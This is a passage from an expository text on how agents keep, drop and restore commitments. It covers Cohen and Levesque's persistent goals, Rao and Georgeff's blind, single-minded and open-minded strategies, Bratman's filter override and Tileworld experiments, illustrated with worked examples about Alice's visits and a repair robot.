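This works when the pharmacy runs out of the heart drug. Alice believes that she won't take it, so she doesn't intend to, and the rule about the stomach drug no longer applies. But suppose the pharmacy has the heart drug and a norm forbids her to take it. Norms don't remove ordinary intentions, so she still has the ordinary intention to take the heart drug, and the rule still applies. Taking the stomach drug then becomes a social intention, but taking the heart drug does not. An agent that acts on its social intentions would take only the stomach drug.

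A belief rule avoids this:

heart drug ⇒ stomach drug

This rule converts to every attitude, as does the rule that Alice brings chocolates when she visits John. She therefore has a social intention to take the stomach drug only if she has one to take the heart drug. The disadvantage is that the rule represents a preference as if it were a fact about what she does.

The repair replaces one rule with another, so it adds nothing to the size of the theory. Alternatively, the designer can rank whole combinations in a single list:

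both drugs ⊙ heart drug only ⊙ neither

The stomach drug alone is not on this list, because it is worse than taking nothing. But the program doesn't know what "both drugs" means, so the designer has to add rules for when a combination is impossible:

¬heart drug ⇒ ¬both drugs

¬stomach drug ⇒ ¬both drugs

¬heart drug ⇒ ¬heart drug only

Either repair can become large as the number of choices grows. If each of n yes-or-no choices may depend on all the others, a designer may need a separate rule for each choice in every combination of the rest, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules in total. That is 4 rules for two choices, 12 for three and 5,120 for ten. A list of whole combinations would need up to 1,024 items for ten choices, plus the rules connecting each combination to its parts. If each choice depends on only one other, ten choices need at most 20 conditional rules, much as a CP-net stays small when each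 feature has few parents.

These savings depend on the designer knowing which choices interact. If nobody tells the designer that the stomach drug is useless without the heart drug, the two original rules are consistent, and the program will apply them without reporting a fault.

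## Keeping, dropping and restoring a commitment

After Alice chooses objectives that fit together, circumstances may change before she achieves them. Her commitment to visiting her parents makes a difference when a better option turns up, or when checking whether the visit is still her best option takes time she needs for something else. Otherwise, she would act the same way if she had no commitment and just found the visit her best option every time she checked.

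*A static theory of promises* (2008) gives the example of someone walking past a shop. She sees a gadget in the window and intends to buy it, but drops the intention when she notices the price. If the price is good but the shop is closed, she may commit herself to buying the gadget later. This commitment lasts until she buys the gadget or something unexpected overrides the commitment. It isn't a promise, because she hasn't told anyone.

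### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque built their theory of intention on goals of this lasting kind. An agent with a persistent goal believes that it has not yet achieved the goal, and keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never will. In the simplest version of the theory, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal to first believe that it is about to do the action and then do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If Alice intends to visit her parents and runs into them at the supermarket, she has seen them but has not carried out her intention. Cohen and Levesque also wanted their theory to fit Bratman's observation that agents keep track of whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again after a failure. It does so because an agent keeps a persistent goal after a failed attempt unless it concludes that it can never succeed.

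Suppose Alice is driving to her parents' house when John phones to say that he has come home early. He lives on the other side of town, so she would have to turn back to see him. If visiting her parents is a persistent goal, she drives on, because she has not arrived and nothing John said makes her believe that she never will.

Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical. They also allow a relativized commitment, which an agent may drop when it believes that some other specified condition holds. If Alice's commitment to her parents depends on John's being away, she may turn back when he calls. Whether an agent may drop a goal therefore depends on the conditions attached to it, and the theory gives no method for choosing them. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises the theory for leaving these "other reasons" for dropping a goal unanalysed. According to the same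 paper, the later BDI logics all treated intentions as primitive instead of adopting Cohen and Levesque's definition.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff describe three strategies of commitment, which differ in what ends an intention:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
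| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the outcome as a goal |

Each strategy corresponds to an axiom. For single-minded agents, it is

INTEND(A◇p) → A(INTEND(A◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇p)))

Here ◇ means "eventually", A means "on every future path" and E means "on at least one future path". U means "until", but also allows the agent to keep its intention forever. The axiom requires an agent that intends p to keep intending it until it believes p or no longer believes that any path leads to p.

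When John phones, the blind agent drives on to her parents. The single-minded agent does too, because her parents are still at home and she can still reach them. The open-minded agent may turn back if her goal is now to see John instead of her parents, but she keeps going if seeing her parents is still her goal.

If her parents had gone out for the day instead, the single-minded agent would give up the visit when she heard. So would the open-minded agent, since an agent in this logic can only have goals it believes are achievable. The blind agent, as informally described, would drive on to an empty house. But the formal version can't represent this, because Rao and Georgeff's other axioms let an agent intend only what it believes possible. A blind agent that has not yet succeeded must therefore keep believing that it can.

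Single-minded commitment is also slightly weaker than a persistent goal. Suppose Alice's parents don't answer the phone, and she no longer knows whether she can visit them. If she is single-minded, she drops the goal because she no longer believes the visit is possible. If the visit is a persistent goal, she keeps it because she doesn't yet believe it will never happen. The tests for moving down duty lists and outcome lists in the 2016 logic differ in the same way.

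Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blind agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded, since nothing else can end its intention. The other two kinds of agent will also come to believe they have succeeded if the option, or the goal, lasts long enough. If their beliefs are also true, all three actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff admit that these theorems are less useful than they would like, because the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and because the agent can't make sure its options stay open.

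They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about the outcome as it goes. They consider it reasonable to expect an agent to keep these beliefs in a world without surprises, but John's phone call is a surprise.

An agent can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Alice might then give up seeing her parents to see John, but while she is still going to her parents, she would not reconsider her route.

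### The filter and its override

Under all three strategies, an agent reconsiders a commitment only when some condition fails. Bratman and colleagues ask how an agent should react when a new option appears while its plan still works. Their compatibility filter excludes the option if it conflicts with the plan. To limit the computation this check needs, a designer might have the filter exclude only options that overlap with planned actions in time and place. They accept that such a filter may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

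The override works alongside the filter and sets the conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it is incompatible with the agent's plan. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent compares it with the plan and may well decide to keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it doesn't. Either can be a mistake, as they show with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do and sets out for the first carrying a new picture tube for a broken display.

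| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | reconsiders, and turns it up | yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | reconsiders, and repairs it | no, because working this out costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | no |
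| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | uses her own without reconsidering | yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers and easy to compare | uses her own without reconsidering | no |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, but comparing them would disrupt important work | uses her own without reconsidering | yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the inferior tube. A designer should not count this as a fault, because the better tube would not have made up for the time needed to choose it.

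No override can get every case right. If it were triggered only by options worth adopting, the agent could adopt any option that triggered it without deliberating. A designer therefore has to aim for an override that works well on average. If new tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider when she finds an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste her time. If all tubes are nearly the same, she should usually ignore a spare. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the override itself, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

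### Testing commitment in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) gave researchers a simulated world whose rate of change they could control, so they could test how much commitment helps. A robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid with obstacles, and new holes appear while it works. The grid is an abstract version of an office where a robot delivers messages. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for reconsidering plans to depend largely on the environment.

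Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how they implemented the filter override. The robot reconsiders its target when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

where v is a threshold that the experimenter sets. If v is 3, a robot on its way to a 5-point hole ignores a 7-point hole but reconsiders for a 9-point one. With a negative threshold, it will even reconsider for some holes that are worth less.

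A negative v can be useful, because a hole worth fewer points may be the better choice if it takes less work to fill. One of Pollack and Ringuette's methods of deliberation calculates a hole's likely value by dividing its score by the robot's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. Suppose the robot is heading for a 10-point hole four steps away, and the tile needed is three steps from the hole. The likely value is 10 / (4 + 6) = 1. A new 6-point hole then appears one step away, with a tile one step from it, so its likely value is 6 / (1 + 2) = 2. Deliberation would favour the new hole. But the override compares only the points, and the difference is 6 − 10 = −4, so the new hole reaches deliberation only if v is below −4.

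Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, set in advance when an agent would reconsider its intentions, instead of using an override. They compared three types of agent in a simplified Tileworld. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, an intermediate agent reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold agent never reconsidered until it had carried out its current intention. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani objects to calling an agent that never changes its plans "bold" and prefers "stubborn".

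The time spent planning affects this comparison, because a cautious agent plans more often. Suppose a hole is twelve steps away, each step takes one tick, and the agent stands still while it plans. The cautious agent plans before every step, the intermediate agent plans before every fourth step, and the bold agent plans only once.

| Time for each round of planning | Cautious | Intermediate | Bold |
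|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 24 ticks | 15 ticks | 13 ticks |
| 4 ticks | 60 ticks | 24 ticks | 16 ticks |

If the hole closes after 20 ticks, the cautious agent arrives too late even when planning is quick. When planning is slow, only the bold agent arrives in time. But if the hole closes just after the second step, the bold agent walks ten more steps for nothing, the intermediate agent two, and the cautious agent none. An agent that plans slowly therefore has to accept more pointless journeys, because it can avoid them only by planning more often.

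#### Later rules for reconsidering

A fixed timetable ignores what has happened since the last round of planning. Cariani describes a later rule by Schut and colleagues that takes some account of it. The agent compares its distance from the hole it intends to fill with

average distance to a place on the board / number of new holes since it last deliberated

The agent divides its average distance to places on the board by the number of new holes. It keeps its plan if this ratio is larger than the distance to its intended hole, and otherwise reconsiders. Suppose the intended hole is six steps away and the average distance is ten. After one new hole the ratio is 10, so the agent keeps going. After two it is 5, so the agent reconsiders. An agent near the edge of the board is also more likely to keep its plan, since places are further away from it on average.

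Schut and colleagues present this as reasoning about whether to reason. Cariani doubts that the label adds anything, since the agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings. The test is also rough, because it counts a worthless hole in a distant corner the same as a valuable one next to the agent.

Cariani proposes that the filter check only features that affect desirability and that the agent already knows or can estimate with little effort. For Tileworld, these might be points and distance. Each feature has its own threshold, and the agent reconsiders if a new option beats the current one by more than the threshold on at least one feature. An obvious alternative is to compare how desirable the two options are overall, but Cariani argues that this would take almost as much effort as deliberating, so the filter would no longer save any.

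This rule covers many tasks, and Pollack and Ringuette's override is a special case of it in which points are the only feature. However, it can miss an option that is slightly better on every feature. If an option is better by 1 on each of five features and every threshold is 2, nothing triggers the override, even though the improvements may add up to a lot. Cariani has not tested the rule in simulations and calls for comparing it with rival rules.

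### When John comes home

The 2016 logic has no such filter. It derives Alice's intentions from the facts, rules and priorities she has now, with no record of what she intended before. Governatori and colleagues note that many other authors have studied when an agent should pursue or drop a goal, and they call such analysis "orthogonal" to their own.

When Alice set out, her theory included the fact that John was away, so she intended to visit her parents. After John calls, we delete that fact and run the program again. Alice no longer believes that she won't visit him. Visiting him is first on her list, so it becomes her intention and she turns the car round.

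Suppose, as before, that visiting John is worth 10 to her and visiting her parents 7, and that turning back now costs her 4.

| Option | Value when she set out, had John been at home | Value from where she is now |
|---|---|---|
| Visit John | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Visit her parents | 7 | 7 |

She goes to John if she ignores the downsides of turning back, but she should keep going to her parents if she counts them. The 4 must include only the downsides from this point on, such as the extra driving, a shorter afternoon and her mother's disappointment. The time she has already spent on the road is gone whichever way she drives.

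She should turn back only if it costs less than 3. It may cost less than that in the first few minutes and 3 or more half an hour later, so the same phone call can justify different decisions depending on when it comes. If John keeps changing his plans and she ignores the cost of turning, three turns at 4 each would cost her 12, more than either visit is worth.

An agent that reran the 2016 algorithm after every change would be as cautious as Kinny and Georgeff's most cautious agent. The algorithm is fast, so this would not necessarily waste much computing time, and Pollack and Ringuette said that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. But fast deliberation doesn't prevent the losses that come from changing course, so Alice could work out her new intention instantly and still end up worse off by acting on it.

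A designer can add rules to keep her on the road:

set out for parents ⇒U ¬visit John

set out for parents ⇒U visit parents

The upper rule must be stronger than the Saturday rule to remove the intention to visit John. The lower rule is necessary because the Saturday list does not move past John unless Alice believes she won't visit him. With both rules, she continues to her parents. But she would also continue if turning back cost only 1, because the rules contain no numbers. The designer could make them apply only when she is more than halfway there, as a rough substitute for the break-even point.

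An override based on Cariani's rule would handle the call differently. If one of the features is how much Alice enjoys the company, and its threshold is 2, John's lead of 3 exceeds it and she reconsiders. She then considers what she would lose by turning back and keeps her plan. Like Rosie when she replaces the old tube after all, Alice has spent time on deliberation that changed nothing, though the calculation was short.

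### Restoring a goal

Recomputing has an advantage when an obstacle disappears. If John phones before Alice has left the house, she should again intend the visit she had abandoned. The 2016 logic produces this result without further rules, because John's absence removed her intention but not her desire or her goal.

Under the definition of a persistent goal, by contrast, Alice may drop the goal once she believes that she will never see John that afternoon, and nothing in the definition restores it if she turns out to be wrong. In the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, the desire behind an abandoned plan may remain and lead to new deliberation if a suitable opportunity arises. Alice could then form a new intention to visit John.

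*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) uses a formalism in which an agent's ranked goals are separate from its intentions. The intentions are, roughly, the goals that the agent can still achieve together, with higher-ranked goals taking precedence. They change when the agent's knowledge changes, whether through its own action or an outside event. For example, Alice ranks visiting John above visiting her parents. While John is away, she intends to visit her parents. When he comes back, she again intends to visit him.

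This hierarchy resembles a fallback list, but an agent can intend its lower levels along with the higher ones, not only in place of them. If Alice had time for both visits, she would intend both under the hierarchy but only the visit to John under her Saturday list.

A goal can also return because the agent was wrong to think it had succeeded. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes a programming language with a default commitment strategy, under which an agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it. Suppose Alice wants to arrive with both chocolates and flowers. Once she believes she has the chocolates, getting them is no longer one of her goals. If she then finds she left them in the shop, getting them becomes a goal again.

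*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers another possibility, in which the agent never drops the commitment. Each intention is a record that includes a target, a priority, a condition for keeping it in force and a condition for ending it. A separate calculation determines whether the intention is active at a given moment, so an intention can be dormant and still be one of the agent's standing commitments. Alice's intention to see John could be dormant while he is away and become active when he returns.

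This makes restoring the intention easy, but a dormant intention to see John this afternoon would break Bratman's rule that intentions should fit the agent's beliefs. To respect that rule, a designer could change the intention to something the agent still thinks possible, such as seeing John when he is next at home. The designer also has to write the conditions for keeping and ending each intention. These conditions can include the "other reasons" that Cohen and Levesque left open, but someone still has to decide what those reasons are.

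### Revising the rest of the plan

Cariani separates reconsideration of an intention, which reopens a question, from revision, which makes the remaining plans coherent after the answer has changed. In his example, a traveller has planned a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington on the same dates. She may reconsider and decide on the concert, but she must then also cancel her hotel in New York.

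In the language with the default commitment strategy, dropping a goal also removes every goal that entails it. If Alice drops the goal of seeing her parents, she also loses any goal of seeing both her parents and John, because she can't do both without seeing her parents. If she still wants to see John, she needs a separate goal for that.

When two intentions conflict, the agent often doesn't have to drop either completely. Suppose Alice planned to spend six of her ten free weekend hours with John and three at lunch with her parents, but now has to work and has only eight hours left. If she cancels the lunch, she keeps a day with John worth 10. If she instead moves one step down John's list, to lunch with him, and keeps the lunch with her parents, she needs only six hours, and the two lunches are worth 4 + 10 = 14. The fallback lists are useful here because they contain smaller versions of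 both visits.

An agent that changes as little as possible can still miss a better plan. Suppose Alice has all ten hours, but John can now manage only lunch. If she moves down his list and leaves everything else alone, she again gets two lunches worth 14. But John's change also frees three hours, which makes room for a whole day with her parents. A day with them and lunch with John takes nine hours and is worth 12 + 4 = 16. This plan requires her to reopen the arrangement with her parents, although nothing has gone wrong with it. Since the new plan is worth 2 more, it is worthwhile only if the disadvantage of making the change is less than 2.
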